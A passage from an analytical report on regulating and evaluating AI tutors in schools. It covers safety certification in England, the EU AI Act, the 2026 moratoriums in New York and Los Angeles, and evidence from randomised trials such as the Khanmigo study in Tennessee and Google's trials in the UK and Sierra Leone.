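The other main criticism is that a safety scheme does not assess whether a product improves learning, which is the reason for buying it. When the House of Lords debated the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill, members proposed amendment 238, which would have required a statutory code of practice on the efficacy of edtech within 18 months and a certification scheme for minimum teaching standards, according to Parallel Parliament's record of the bill. The government rejected the proposals. According to 5Rights, the minister, Baroness Smith, replied that "whether a tool improves learning is not a universal yes or no question". The charity answered that makers who claim their tool improves learning should be able to demonstrate this with clear, independent evidence.

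Baroness Smith is right that a tutor may help in one school and not in another, and that its effect will change as the software does. The effects of medicines and reading schemes vary too, and researchers still measure their averages. Her point is a good reason not to put a pass mark for learning on a certificate, but it doesn't justify leaving schools without the evidence. An official rating can report the quality of the evidence without giving a yes-or-no verdict, as the Education Endowment Foundation's padlocks do.

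A better argument for keeping learning out of the entry test is that nobody can measure what a new tutor teaches until a school has tried it. The government has given a different body the job of finding out what works. Parallel Parliament's *Education* reports that the department wants companies to produce more evidence and has been piloting ways to assess their products through an EdTech Evidence Board. Splitting the work this way is reasonable as long as both assessments exist. If the safety scheme opens years before anyone publishes ratings for learning, the only official mark available will cover safety, while many schools want to know whether a product helps children learn.

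### A union's contract terms

American schools have no national certifier, and the American Federation of Teachers, one of the country's two big teaching unions, has tried to get safety promises directly from companies. It has written a contract rider, which is extra terms that a district adds to its agreement with a supplier. The rider contains ten principles, and Microsoft and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, have accepted it. A small district could not have negotiated much with either company alone.

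A district can adopt a rider quickly, because it needs no new law or team of assessors, and can enforce the terms if the supplier breaks them. This makes a rider stronger than England's standards, which a school can enforce against a supplier only if they are written into the contract. But a supplier that signs a rider is only promising future conduct, and nobody has to test the product first. If a chatbot encourages a pupil to keep a secret from her parents, the district has to find out after the conversation has happened, prove that it broke the contract and pay lawyers to argue the case.

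Who signs the rider also matters, because many products for schools come from small companies that build on a large company's model. A promise by Anthropic to a district would not by itself bind a start-up that built its tutor on Claude. England's department handles this more neatly by making the seller responsible for meeting the standards, even when the fault lies further up the supply chain. A district could get most of the benefit of both approaches by requiring the seller to pass an outside test and sign the rider.

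### The European Union's rules

The European Union has gone furthest in turning such requirements into law. Its AI Act, passed in 2024, treats several uses of AI in education as high-risk, including deciding who gets into a school, judging what level of education someone should receive, evaluating what pupils have learned and watching for cheating in tests. Evaluating what pupils have learned includes using the results to steer what they learn next. An AI tutor that marks a child's answers and chooses her next lesson would therefore probably be high-risk, while a chatbot that only explains photosynthesis on request probably would not be.

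The EU will require makers of high-risk AI systems to assess the risks, keep records, allow human oversight and meet standards of accuracy, among other duties. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as education. Until then, a European school that buys an AI tutor can't assume its maker has met them.

Even after that date, most schools won't get an independent check. For high-risk systems in education, the Act lets the maker assess its own product and declare that it conforms. Authorities can investigate and impose fines, so a company has more reason to be truthful than it would in a voluntary statement. But the assessment is still closer to Teachmate's announcement than to certification by an outside body. The Act handles updates more carefully, requiring a new assessment after a substantial change unless the maker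 planned for the change and covered it in the first one. The FDA allows something similar for medical devices.

The Act also bans some products outright. Since 2 February 2025, nobody in the EU may use AI in schools to infer people's emotions from biometric data, such as their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. Software that uses a webcam to identify which pupils look bored is therefore illegal. The European Commission's guidance does not treat the analysis of typed words alone as emotion recognition, so a chatbot may check a pupil's messages for signs of despair. That distinction is probably sensible, because a child's written words are usually better evidence of how she feels than her facial expression.

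An AI counsellor that only reads and writes text appears in neither the education list nor the ban. The rules for medical devices, which can involve an outside assessor, may apply if its maker sells it as a treatment, but may not if its maker calls it a wellbeing companion. European law could therefore require more paperwork for an AI tutor that picks fractions exercises than for an app that talks to suicidal teenagers.

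### What a head teacher could conclude from a mark

Suppose a head teacher in England is choosing a maths chatbot for her 13-year-olds, and one of the three on her list has a government safety certificate. If the assessors tested the product itself, she knows that a particular version withheld answers, blocked harmful content and sent alerts in most of the tests. She has good reason to prefer it to the other two, and she can spend her time on questions the assessors couldn't answer, such as who will read the alerts at night. She still doesn't know whether her pupils would learn more algebra with it than from their usual homework.

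A head teacher might easily take a safety certificate as evidence that a product works. Tes' *Danger of edtech 'Wild West' for schools, warns minister* (2026) reports the education minister Paul Waugh's view that schools want to be certain the products they buy are safe. They also want to know what works, according to the Department for Education's *Approaches to developing the education technology EdTech impact testbed scoping report*. A busy buyer with one official mark to go on may use it to answer both questions. Some of the criteria would encourage this, because "gives hints before answers" sounds like a description of good teaching. A salesman could also encourage it without lying, by putting "government-certified AI tutor" on the brochure.

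A disclaimer in the small print probably won't prevent the mistake. The department could do more by adding a line to the certificate, below the safety result, product version and test date, that gives the best independent evidence on learning. For most AI products today, that line would read "none found". Under the existing standards, suppliers are not supposed to exaggerate what their tools can do. The department could make this a condition of keeping the certificate, and withdraw it from any company that advertised it as proof that children learn.

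## The case for keeping AI away from pupils until it is proven

Some parents and politicians think schools should keep a student-facing AI product out of classrooms until the seller has shown with independent evidence that it works, even if it has passed a safety test.

People who want AI kept away from pupils until it is proven start from the fact that children have to be at school. A family can delete an app it dislikes at home, but a seven-year-old can't really refuse one her teacher puts in front of her, and she is too young to consent to an experiment. Her parents may not know she is using it. A petition, *Call For Five-Year Pause on Gen AI in Schools*, complains that some schools have introduced generative AI (AI that produces new text, images or sound) without parents' consent. Robert Carroll, who chairs the New York State Assembly's committee on education technology, contrasts proven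 ways of teaching young children with "experimenting on children with rapidly evolving technology", according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026).

Harm to a child's development may also take years to show. Jabari Brisport, a state senator and former maths teacher, said New York had more than a decade of research on phones and social media before it banned phones in schools, and he was glad the city wasn't waiting that long again. Tollon and Wieczorek told the UK Parliament in *Written evidence by Dr. Fabio Tollon and Dr. Michał Wieczorek (AIE0099)* that there is no long-term evidence on how sustained learning through AI affects children. They worry that damage to a child's sense of self or capacity for relationships would be hard to undo.

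People who hold this view think the seller should have to prove that a product helps pupils. As State Senator Robert Jackson puts it, "progress must earn its place in the classroom". Who has the burden of proof matters most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose the results of a reading tutor's trial are consistent with anything from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 10. The district would keep the tutor if critics had to prove harm, but turn it down if the seller had to prove benefit. Hardly any AI products have been tested in a good trial, so most purchases depend on who has to provide the proof.

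Putting the burden of proof on the seller seems fair, since the seller has the usage data and stands to profit, but that depends on what the seller has to prove. A company can show that children read better after a year with its product. A rule that also required proof that nothing will go wrong six years later would amount to a permanent ban, because no company could provide it.

Most campaigners ask for a pause of a fixed length. Haimson's petition to New York City, *Please enact a two-year moratorium on the use of generative AI*, asks for two years. Candidates for Chicago's school board have been signing a pledge to demand three, according to Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026). Teachers in California have called for a statewide pause. A fixed term puts little burden on sellers, though, because they can wait for it to run out. If a pause ended only after a good trial, sellers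 would have a reason to pay for one.

### New York and Los Angeles

On 2 September 2026, the two largest school districts in the United States both revealed that they were keeping pupils away from generative AI for the 2026–27 school year. New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, announced the city's policy at a press conference. In Los Angeles, senior administrators had made the decision on their own authority, and school board members learned of it at a committee meeting (Blume, 2026, *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use*).

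| | New York City | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils covered | Nearly 600,000, from classes for two-year-olds to eighth grade (about age 14) | About 378,000, in every grade |
| What the ban covers | All software with student-facing generative AI | Generative AI on district laptops and tablets |
| What it leaves alone | Assistive technology for pupils with disabilities, and tools that English learners need | Pupils' own devices, unless they sign in to a district account |
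| Older pupils | Five pilots for up to 50,000 pupils, supervised use in career courses, and two 45-minute lessons about AI | The same ban |
| Teachers | May plan lessons with AI but not grade with it | May use AI |
| Next step | Advisory report due in April 2027 | Committee recommendations due by the end of the school year |

The Los Angeles figure comes from Dale's *LAUSD students barred from AI use in a surprise to school board* (2026). Pupils there aged 13 and over could previously use approved AI tools after a lesson on digital citizenship, according to K-12 Dive's *LAUSD restricts all students from using AI tools* (2026).

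New York goes further on products that deal with pupils' feelings, banning companion chatbots in every grade. *NYC's DOE AI Ban?* (Hidalgo, 2026) calls this the widest and least discussed part of the policy. New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* also reserves counselling and crisis support for qualified staff and rules out AI for "behavior monitoring". Read plainly, that excludes AI counsellors at any age and perhaps some AI monitors.

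It is less clear which products the ban covers. An adviser to the mayor said the city would switch off the AI in Amira, the reading tutor, although the written restrictions apply only to generative AI and Amira Learning has said that its software never writes its own material. Either the city is reading its rule broadly or the product has changed. Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026) reports that officials were still working out how much AI a product could contain and had admitted they had little hard data on how much AI schools were using.

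Neither district has said what evidence would end its pause. Los Angeles says its restrictions will stay while it reviews teaching uses and safeguards. In *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026), Mamdani was asked why he had chosen one year when parents wanted two. He said the city would extend or amend the policy depending on results, which he didn't specify, and on feedback from principals, teachers and pupils. A usable condition for a reading tutor might be an independent randomised trial with children of the same age that finds a worthwhile gain, with English learners doing no worse.

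Mamdani gave a reason for the pause that evidence could overturn. He said he had yet to see a study showing that AI benefits elementary and middle school pupils, apart from research sponsored by companies that stand to profit. He has good reason to give less weight to company research, but not to ignore it.

New York's pilots won't supply the missing evidence, because they take place in high schools and the ban mainly covers younger children. If 16-year-olds write better essays after using Quill, one of the five tools, the city would learn almost nothing about whether a reading tutor helps six-year-olds. Pupils also get little exposure to the tools. Quill's limit of 15 minutes a week comes to about nine hours over a school year.

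The city could still learn a lot about older pupils from the pilots. If the 50,000 places were split evenly, each tool would have about 10,000 pupils. With a comparison group of the same size, that is enough to detect a fairly small effect, even if the city assigned whole classes at random. At present, any high school may apply, officials judge applications case by case, and the city is developing what it calls a "limited evaluation plan".

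Even if a seller brought good evidence, somebody would have to assess it. The mayor promised a review that would include each product's effect on teaching. But the schools say that their existing review covers data privacy and security, and that the city is still building the capacity to judge whether a product teaches well.

A pause with no stated condition for ending it can end for reasons unrelated to evidence. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*, reports that both districts had earlier restricted ChatGPT. Los Angeles banned it in December 2022, and New York blocked it a month later. By May 2023 New York's chancellor was ready to "embrace" it, and by August the Los Angeles superintendent was considering looser rules. No trial of what pupils learned with ChatGPT over a school year could have finished by then.

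### England's tutoring programme

In England, the government is paying for new AI tutors while critics ask it to stop. It wants to give poorer children the kind of individual help that richer families buy. The UK government's *450,000 disadvantaged pupils could benefit from AI tutoring tools* reports that only one in four disadvantaged pupils gets at least a grade 5 in both English and maths at GCSE, the exams taken at 16, compared with over half of other pupils. The government plans for the tools to help 450,000 disadvantaged pupils a year, and they are due in schools by the end of 2027. Companies that won places in the tender were to start testing in schools in the summer of 2026.

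On 28 September 2026, Hiemstra (2026) shared an open letter online titled "Pause the rollout of AI-mediated tutoring in England". Other critics had already objected. Researchers told Chantler-Hicks (2026) that the evidence on AI tutoring was "in its infancy" (*DfE’s AI tutoring plan prompt calls for more research*). Human tutors fear that the tools will lack oversight and put children at risk, according to *Talk to us before rolling out AI tools, tutors tell DfE* (Kenney, 2026). *Prototype testing, scaling, and standardizing AI tutors in schools*, a critique of the programme, objects to using schools as "living laboratories" and argues that the government is locking in a model shaped by companies such as Google and Pearson before a proper public debate.

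The programme doesn't appear to include a randomised trial. The planned national benchmarks will check that tools are accurate, suitable for pupils' ages and safe, according to Schools Week's *DfE invites bids from AI tutoring pilot partners*. Those checks don't measure learning. The timetable leaves room for a trial, because a full school year falls between the first tests and the planned release. The government could offer the tools to a random half of the schools that volunteer and compare maths results the following summer.

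Both sides of this argument are stronger for disadvantaged pupils, who have the most to gain from an AI tutor that works and the least money to make up for a wasted year if it doesn't. Small-group tuition by people is an alternative with a better record, since researchers have studied it for much longer. Testing could continue during a pause in the rollout, and if the letter's supporters accept that, they and the government may disagree less than they appear to.

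### What pupils do when a school blocks a tool

The most common objection to a ban is that pupils will use AI anyway, without a teacher nearby. In *Pause AI in Schools. But Not Before You Do This First*, Yvette Renteria, chief program officer at Common Sense Media, cites the organisation's nationally representative study of American teenagers, completed before the two bans. In the study, 44% of teenagers said their school had banned an AI tool, and 59% of that group said they had used the tool anyway on a personal device. So out of every 100 teenagers, about 26 reported getting round a ban, and 18 reported a ban but did not report getting round it.

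These numbers show that some pupils still use AI despite a ban, but not that bans push pupils towards unsupervised AI. Many of the 26 may have used the same chatbot at home before the school blocked it. To find out, researchers would need to compare home use among pupils at schools that block AI with home use among pupils at similar schools that don't. The survey was of teenagers, while most of the children covered by New York's ban are younger. A six-year-old who loses her AI reading tutor is unlikely to open ChatGPT at home instead.

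Supporters of a pause can also fairly reply that pupils' private use of AI doesn't oblige a school to buy it. Teenagers buy energy drinks on the way to school, but that is no reason for the canteen to stock them. Private use strengthens the case for buying only if the school's tool would replace something worse. It might, because Renteria reports that leading chatbots missed signs of suicidal thinking in her organisation's tests. But schools can ask the seller to prove this benefit like any other, and a trial could record how much pupils in each group use chatbots at home.

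Renteria supports bans as a way to gain time, but wants schools to teach children about AI in the meantime. She thinks New York's two lessons a year are too few. That seems right, since a school can teach why a chatbot acts like a friend without licensing one.

Keeping AI away from pupils is also hard to enforce. A district can block a chatbot much more reliably than it can remove AI from everything pupils use. Victor Lee, a Stanford education professor, told Klein (2026), in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, that generative AI is now in so many products that schools will struggle to separate it out. Google puts an AI summary above its search results, for example, and the Los Angeles school district could only tell pupils not to interact with it. Kelly Clancy, who leads a New York parents' group, calls this a "lazy argument" for not trying, and thinks restrictions can push companies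 to remove the worst features. But big suppliers can push back. *How will LAUSD respond to Google’s AI mandate?* (Yu, 2026) reports that in November the district was reviewing an announcement that Google would not let schools use its search engine unless they opted in to AI.

### A ban that stops the research

The deeper problem with a complete ban is that nobody can prove a product works in schools if no school may use it. A district can wait for trials from elsewhere, but then it relies on other people's children, who also have to be at school, to take the risk. It is hard to see why experimenting on a seven-year-old would be wrong in Queens but acceptable in Tennessee.

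The best way to test AI while keeping unproven products away from pupils is to exempt research done with consent. A product would first pass a safety check. Parents would get a plain description of the study, and either they or the child could refuse. An outside team would then run a randomised trial with the children whose families agreed. Families who volunteer may differ from those who don't, so the result might not hold for everyone, but the comparison within the trial would be fair. Asking for consent also meets much of the moral objection that schools experiment on children without asking.

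Some New York City schools already used Amira, and the city could have switched off the AI in a random half of them and compared reading scores in the spring. That would have protected half the children immediately and shown whether they lost anything by going without it. Instead, the city switched it off in all of them, which left no comparison group. New Mexico had the same problem because it required the AI everywhere.

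### Whether books ever met this standard

Schools have often changed how they teach without rigorously testing the change first. Los Angeles bought tablets with a curriculum that Pearson had barely begun to write, and districts kept buying ordinary software after a national trial found no significant gains. Few textbooks have been through a randomised trial. For decades many American teachers encouraged beginners to guess words from pictures and context, though research favoured teaching them to sound words out. Tollon and Wieczorek therefore give schools too much credit when they argue that AI is held to a lower standard than other changes to teaching, which they say schools usually pilot and evaluate rigorously before adopting them widely.

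Supporters of the precautionary view would hold AI to a standard that almost nothing else in a classroom has met. The standard could still be right, because the reading example shows how much harm weak standards can do. But supporters need to explain why it should apply to AI and not to a new phonics book.

Some AI products should have to meet a higher standard of proof than a textbook. A teacher can read a whole textbook before handing it out, and every child will get the same words, but nobody can read in advance what a chatbot will write to 10,000 pupils, and the company can change the chatbot overnight. A child may also confide in it. These reasons for demanding more proof depend on what a product does, not on whether it is called "AI". New York's pause covers both chatbots that talk freely with ten-year-olds and software that listens to a child read a fixed story and marks the errors,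 though the reasons apply fully to the first and only weakly to the second.

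## Whether AI tutors raise attainment in ordinary schools

When New York's mayor announced the city's pause in September 2026, he had yet to see an independent study showing that AI helps younger pupils. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026), published the month before, reports on an independent two-year randomised trial of Khan Academy's Khanmigo in Tennessee middle schools. A foundation, two Canadian research councils and J-PAL, a research centre that runs trials of anti-poverty programmes, paid for the trial. Pupils' maths scores rose slightly, but they hardly used the AI and might have gained just as much from the same practice software without it.

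### Two years of Khanmigo in Tennessee

The trial took place in 18 schools in Hamilton County, where pupils who are behind in maths have an extra small-group session of 25 to 40 minutes every day. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades. Pupils in those grades spent the session practising on Khan Academy at their own level and could open Khanmigo with one click. Khanmigo asks questions and gives hints but does not give the answer. The other grades continued their usual extra maths. The trial had 53 clusters (groups assigned as a whole), each consisting of one grade in one school, and 28 of them had Khanmigo while 25 did not.

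The district already tested every pupil three times a year, and the researchers used those tests to measure progress, adjusting for each pupil's starting score:

| Period | Average gain | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| One term (all five terms combined) | 0.040 SD | 0.003 to 0.077 |
| First school year | 0.020 SD | −0.049 to 0.089 |
| Second school year | 0.084 SD | 0.004 to 0.164 |
| One school year (both years combined) | 0.062 SD | −0.007 to 0.131 |

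The program probably helped a little. A gain of 0.06 to 0.08 SD would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd or 53rd. Results looked better in the second year, when pupils practised more, but the improvement could easily be due to chance.

Even a small gain can be good value. The licence cost about $15 per pupil per year, and the schools already had staff for the sessions. Intensive human tutoring usually raises scores by 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations, but it costs several thousand dollars per pupil. A district with remedial sessions to fill could reasonably buy the program on this evidence.

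The researchers registered Tennessee's state test as a second main outcome, but those scores are not in yet. They matter because Khan Academy uses scores from the district's own test, not the state test, to choose each pupil's exercises, so the practice may have prepared pupils for the district's test in particular.

The researchers also matched the messages that 563 pupils sent to Khanmigo in the second year with records of their exercises. Almost all the pupils (96%) tried the tutor at least once, but the median pupil messaged it on only a third of practice days and in only 17% of exercise sessions with a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The largest group, 39%, were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, which may be all that this kind of tutor prompts pupils to write. Others included clicks on suggested prompts, "idk", demands for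 the answer, and requests unrelated to maths, such as for jokes or an essay on the history of pizza.

In January 2026 Khan Academy made the chat window open automatically, but pupils' use of it did not detectably change. It has since redesigned the tutor to interact with pupils throughout practice. The new version might work better, but it reached districts too late for the trial to test it.

### What the AI itself added

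Oreopoulos and Low compared Khan Academy and Khanmigo together with ordinary remedial maths, which often included another practice program. In the comparison grades, four of the 18 schools used no maths software, four used only software, and ten mixed software with teaching and worksheets. The result therefore does not show how an AI tutor compares with no software.

The choice of comparison group can change a trial's result. Suppose struggling pupils gain 7 points in a year with no extra help, 10 with ordinary extra lessons, 12 with practice software, and 12 with the same software plus an AI tutor. A trial of the software with the AI tutor would show a benefit of 5 points, 2 points or nothing, depending on whether the other pupils had no help, ordinary lessons or the software alone. All three trials could be sound. A district that wants to replace its worksheets needs the comparison with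 ordinary lessons, while one that already has the software and is deciding whether to pay extra for the AI needs the comparison with the software alone.

The evidence suggests that Khanmigo added little in Tennessee. In the trial there, an hour of practice raised scores by about 0.007 SD. An earlier study of Khan Academy without the AI, which did not assign pupils at random, found about 0.005 SD an hour on average and nearly 0.009 in the classrooms that practised most efficiently. Among pupils who had Khanmigo, those who mastered more skills made more progress, but chatting more was not associated with greater progress once the researchers allowed for the skills pupils had mastered. The trial changed the software and the tutor together, so these results do not prove that the AI was useless.

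Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) made the missing comparison in the same county in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*. They randomly assigned pupils to use a maths practice platform called NUMI with or without an AI tutor. They also randomly required some pupils to master each step before moving on. The registered plan, *NUMI, Mastery Learning, and Short-Duration Math Practice* (AEA RCT Registry), sets out a single 50-minute lesson and a test a week later.

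The abstract of *Making AI Tutoring Productive* reports that pupils with the AI worked more slowly and attempted fewer questions, but got a higher share of them right. A week later, they had not learned more overall than pupils without it. The trial included 6,997 pupils in 20 schools, according to the November 2026 update of Stanford's evidence review, by Walker, Fesler and colleagues. If most of them took the later test, a trial of that size should detect an overall difference of about 0.07 standard deviations, even without adjusting for earlier scores, so the AI probably had no large effect.

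One encouraging result was that pupils who had both the AI and the mastery rule did better on some questions, though FutureEd reports that these were mainly the easiest fraction questions, which were most like those they had practised. The study covered only a single lesson, so it can't show what would happen over a year.

Other trials use different comparisons, which buyers can easily misread. Walker and colleagues list one in which 770 Taiwanese high school students all had the same AI tutor for Python programming. Half got problems in an order that adapted to them, and they scored 0.15 SD higher than the other half on a certification test taken without help. That is good evidence for adapting the order, but it does not show that an AI tutor beats a teacher. In another trial, 344 English pupils aged 14 and 15 studied two texts. Those who took notes understood and remembered more than those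 who only used a chatbot, although the pupils thought the chatbot was more helpful.

### Google's trials in the UK and Sierra Leone

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five UK secondary schools. The pupils used a maths website called Eedi. When they got the first question in a unit wrong, some received a ready-written hint and others entered a chat with a tutor. In about half of the chats, chosen at random, a human wrote the tutor's messages. In the rest, Google's LearnLM model drafted them, and a human tutor approved, edited or replaced each one before the pupil saw it.

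The best measure of learning was whether pupils correctly answered the first question on the next topic. They did so 66.2% of the time after a chat that LearnLM had drafted, 60.7% after a chat with a human tutor alone, and 56.2% after a hint. The 5.5-point lead over human tutors has a 95% range from −1.4 to 12.4, so the AI-drafted chats were probably at least as good, but may not have been better. One question on the next topic is also a much narrower test than an end-of-year exam.

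The tutors sent about three-quarters of LearnLM's drafts unchanged. In all 3,617 drafts, they found five factual errors and nothing harmful. They most often stepped in to change the pace, because LearnLM kept asking questions after a pupil had lost patience. A school that buys an AI tutor for pupils to use alone would lose these human checks. The trial is better evidence for using AI to help a human tutor support several pupils at once.

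*Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by Google and Fab AI, reports the largest gain, from a trial with 1,763 pupils in 48 maths classes in Sierra Leone. Half the classes, chosen at random, used Guided Learning, the teaching mode of Google's Gemini chatbot, in half of their maths lessons for eight weeks. The teacher set the goal, pupils worked through the material with Gemini in pairs, and the class then discussed it. Pupils in the Gemini classes finished 0.258 standard deviations ahead of those in the other classes (95% interval 0.027 to 0.488).

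Google was testing its own product, but it took some good precautions. It registered its plan in advance, gave both groups of teachers the same training, and hired an outside company, Oxford MeasurEd, to write and score the tests. If the effect were inflated by a factor of 1.7, as Wolf and colleagues found is usual in developers' studies, the real gain would be about 0.15 SD. The inflation may be smaller here, because the outside tests remove one of its usual causes. The AEA RCT Registry lists 1,423 pupils with scores from both tests, about a fifth fewer than enrolled. A buyer should ask whether the missing pupils differed between the two groups.

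It is harder to judge how far the result applies elsewhere. Qualified teachers are scarce in Sierra Leone, so a clear explanation from a chatbot may improve more on what pupils already get there than it would in Leeds or Chattanooga. Google and Fab AI equate the gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra learning, but they base that on the typical pace of learning in low- and middle-income countries, so American and English schools shouldn't expect a gain anywhere near that size.

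Pupils who were already good at maths gained more. The effect rose by 0.195 SD for each standard deviation of starting skill, so a pupil one standard deviation below average would have gained only about 0.06 SD. This is probably the trial's most important result for a school buying a tutor to help children catch up. Google and Fab AI acknowledge the gap and want future versions to do more for weaker pupils.

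### Pupils who barely use the tutor

In Sierra Leone, 69% of pupils in the Gemini classes reached the 12 hours of use Google had asked for, because their teachers built lessons around Gemini. Children who use an AI tutor without a teacher may behave very differently.

*Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) reports two trials of an unnamed AI reading tutor with 355 elementary pupils in two American school districts. Some children worked alone, and others had a person nearby to encourage them and fix technical problems. These helpers were after-school programme staff in one district and middle school pupils in the other.

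As noted earlier, the children working alone averaged two to five minutes a week of a planned hour, though the provider recommended at least 30 minutes. A helper added only about 1 minute a week in one district and 4 in the other, a large percentage increase but almost no extra reading. Reading scores did not improve in either district, and both estimated effects were slightly negative.

Both groups had the tutor, so the trials tested the helper, and neither group used the software enough to show whether the tutor works. The trials do show that children may not use a tutor even when time is scheduled for it. Children who did use it were more likely to be strong readers already and less likely to be receiving special education.

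Tools that teachers build into ordinary lessons may avoid this problem. Walker and colleagues include two studies of Coursemojo, the literacy tool that Sumner County piloted. Sixth-graders who used it scored about 8 points higher on Tennessee's state English test in one study, and 10.5 points higher on Texas's in the other. These results, from nearly 5,000 pupils, are promising, but the researchers didn't assign schools or pupils at random, and another reading test in the second study showed no significant difference.

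### Better practice, worse exams

Using a tutor more is not always better. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) tested two versions of GPT-4 with about 1,000 Turkish high school students during maths practice. One was an ordinary chatbot, and the other gave hints designed by teachers and withheld the solution. A third group of students had only the usual materials. All students had four 90-minute sessions over a semester and then took exams without AI.

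According to a summary on the website Live in the Future, students did 48% better in practice with the ordinary chatbot and 127% better with the hint-based tutor. On the exam, however, the chatbot group scored 17% lower than students who had never had AI. The hint-based tutor avoided that harm, but its students did no better than those without AI. A school that judged either product by its practice scores would have overestimated how much it helped students learn.

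The chatbot probably did harm because students asked it for answers. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found a better outcome among American undergraduates who had 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write about it. Students randomly assigned access to AI scored 0.28 SD higher on a test without it, and were still 0.21 SD ahead a week later. Most of them asked the AI for explanations. The few who mainly had it write for them did worse on the later tests than the other students with AI access. But students chose how to use the AI, so this gap may partly reflect differences between the students.

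The participants were 211 undergraduates at one college, and 12-year-olds may have less self-control. But the two trials together make it hard to claim that chatbots generally help or generally harm learning.

Basing design rules on one trial is also risky. In another experiment that Walker and colleagues summarise, American college students learned more when GPT-5 immediately gave the answer with an explanation than when it first offered encouragement and hints. England's standards call for hints before answers. That may still be right for schoolchildren doing homework, but this isn't settled.

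### Thirty-nine favourable reviews

Summaries of the research are much more positive. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) reports that all 39 meta-analyses of AI in education found substantial benefits. (A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one average.) Patrick O'Neill, a community college professor in Indiana, audited 14 of them and found serious flaws. Researchers had cited those 14 papers more than 3,000 times.

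Some of the flaws were basic. In one of the underlying studies, nursing students who spent three hours a week with an instructor using AI did better than students who had no study sessions. Another study measured whether students felt less anxious after talking to a chatbot. O'Neill also found references to generative AI papers dated before the technology was public. A Nature-branded journal retracted one of the meta-analyses nearly a year after publishing it.

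Combining more studies doesn't remove a bias that most of them share. O'Neill found that two-thirds of journals' calls for papers on AI in education specifically invited research on its benefits. In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, Bartoš and colleagues examined 1,840 results from 67 meta-analyses and found strong evidence of severe publication bias, meaning that favourable results are more likely to be published. They still think it plausible that AI helps, but say the evidence is too poor to guide schools. Ben Williamson, in the National Education Policy Center's *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education*, worries that technology companies will become the main trusted source of evidence because academic research has done so badly.

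*LLAMA LIMA* (2026) is a narrower, regularly updated review that covers only generative AI for learning mathematics. Its second version combines 21 studies and finds an average benefit of 0.42 SD, with a range of 0.13 to 0.72. That average is about seven times the yearly gain from Khanmigo. Short experiments whose tests closely match the material taught often produce larger effects than a year in ordinary schools, so a district shouldn't use the average to predict its own pupils' results.

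Stanford's review, by contrast, excludes most studies. Of the 868 papers its researchers collected between the March review and the November update, only 32 met their standard for showing cause and effect, and most of those involved students beyond school age. Walker and colleagues conclude that AI is more likely to help when students use it to understand something than when they use it to produce work, but that neither use helps consistently. They found no good evidence of lasting gains. For a school deciding what to buy, this review is a much better guide than the 39 positive findings.

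### When the teacher uses the AI

Teachers' use of AI can change how pupils learn, even when pupils don't use it themselves. In *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, Sungu, Lira and Duckworth gave a randomly chosen group of teachers in Turkey a chatbot for preparing lessons, while others worked as usual. The trial ran for 10 weeks in a chain of private schools, according to FutureEd. It involved 193 teachers and 2,816 pupils in 14 schools, according to Kirschner's *Efficient ≠ Good*.

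Intrinsic motivation, meaning interest in a subject for its own sake, fell by 0.11 standard deviations among pupils whose teachers had the chatbot. These pupils also found the courses less enjoyable, though nobody had told them that their teachers were using AI. Exam scores did not change overall, but Walker and colleagues report that they fell among pupils whose teachers had below-median results to begin with. Sungu suspects that teachers were using the chatbot's material with little revision, but the trial didn't test that explanation.

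One trial in private schools does not justify taking AI away from teachers. In an English trial with 259 science teachers, ChatGPT saved 25 minutes of preparation a week with no detectable loss in the quality of lesson plans. But a good lesson plan does not guarantee an interested class, and only the Turkish trial measured pupils' interest. New York and Los Angeles both let teachers use AI while restricting pupils. An authority that required evidence only for products pupils use would never check whether teachers' use of AI affects pupils' interest. It could check this cheaply by giving licences to a random half of the teachers who want them and asking the pupils of both groups a few questions about the course.

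### What a good trial needs

These results suggest what a buyer should look for in a trial of an AI tutor, or write into the contract for one:

1. Pupils take the test without AI. Otherwise a tutor that does the work for them can look like one that teaches them.
2. They take another test later. Contractor and Reyes found that a quarter of the gain had gone after a week. For a product that a school will use all year, a test in the following term would be much more informative.
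3. The main result is the intent-to-treat one, even when pupils leave partway through. In Tennessee, pupils left the remedial sessions when their maths improved. Dropping them from the results would have removed some of the program's successes, so Oreopoulos and Low kept them in.
4. The software records what pupils do, including what they ask the AI and what they do after a mistake. Without these logs, Oreopoulos and Low couldn't have told a tutor that pupils ignored from one that they used without benefit. Researchers should also find out which AI tools the comparison group uses.
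5. The researchers are independent of the vendor and preregister their plan.
6. One group gets the same software with the AI switched off.

The last of these is rare, although it should be among the easiest to arrange. The best trial would have three groups, one given ordinary teaching, one given the software without AI, and one given the software with AI. A district that can manage only two groups should choose the comparison that matches its decision.

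The results of even a good trial no longer apply once the product has changed enough, so researchers need to record which version pupils used. A trial designed to measure attainment may not detect harm to children's development that builds slowly.

### How many schools it takes

A trial can have all of these features and still be too small to help anyone decide. When researchers assign whole schools, they can estimate the smallest effect that a trial would reliably detect:

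Smallest detectable effect = 2.8 × √{[ρ(1 − R²) + (1 − ρ)(1 − R²)/n] / [P(1 − P)J]}

- The 2.8 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size, with the usual 5% risk of a false positive.
- ρ (rho) is the share of the variation in scores that lies between schools, rather than between pupils in the same school.
- R² is the share of the variation that pupils' earlier scores account for.
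- n is the number of pupils who take the test in each school.
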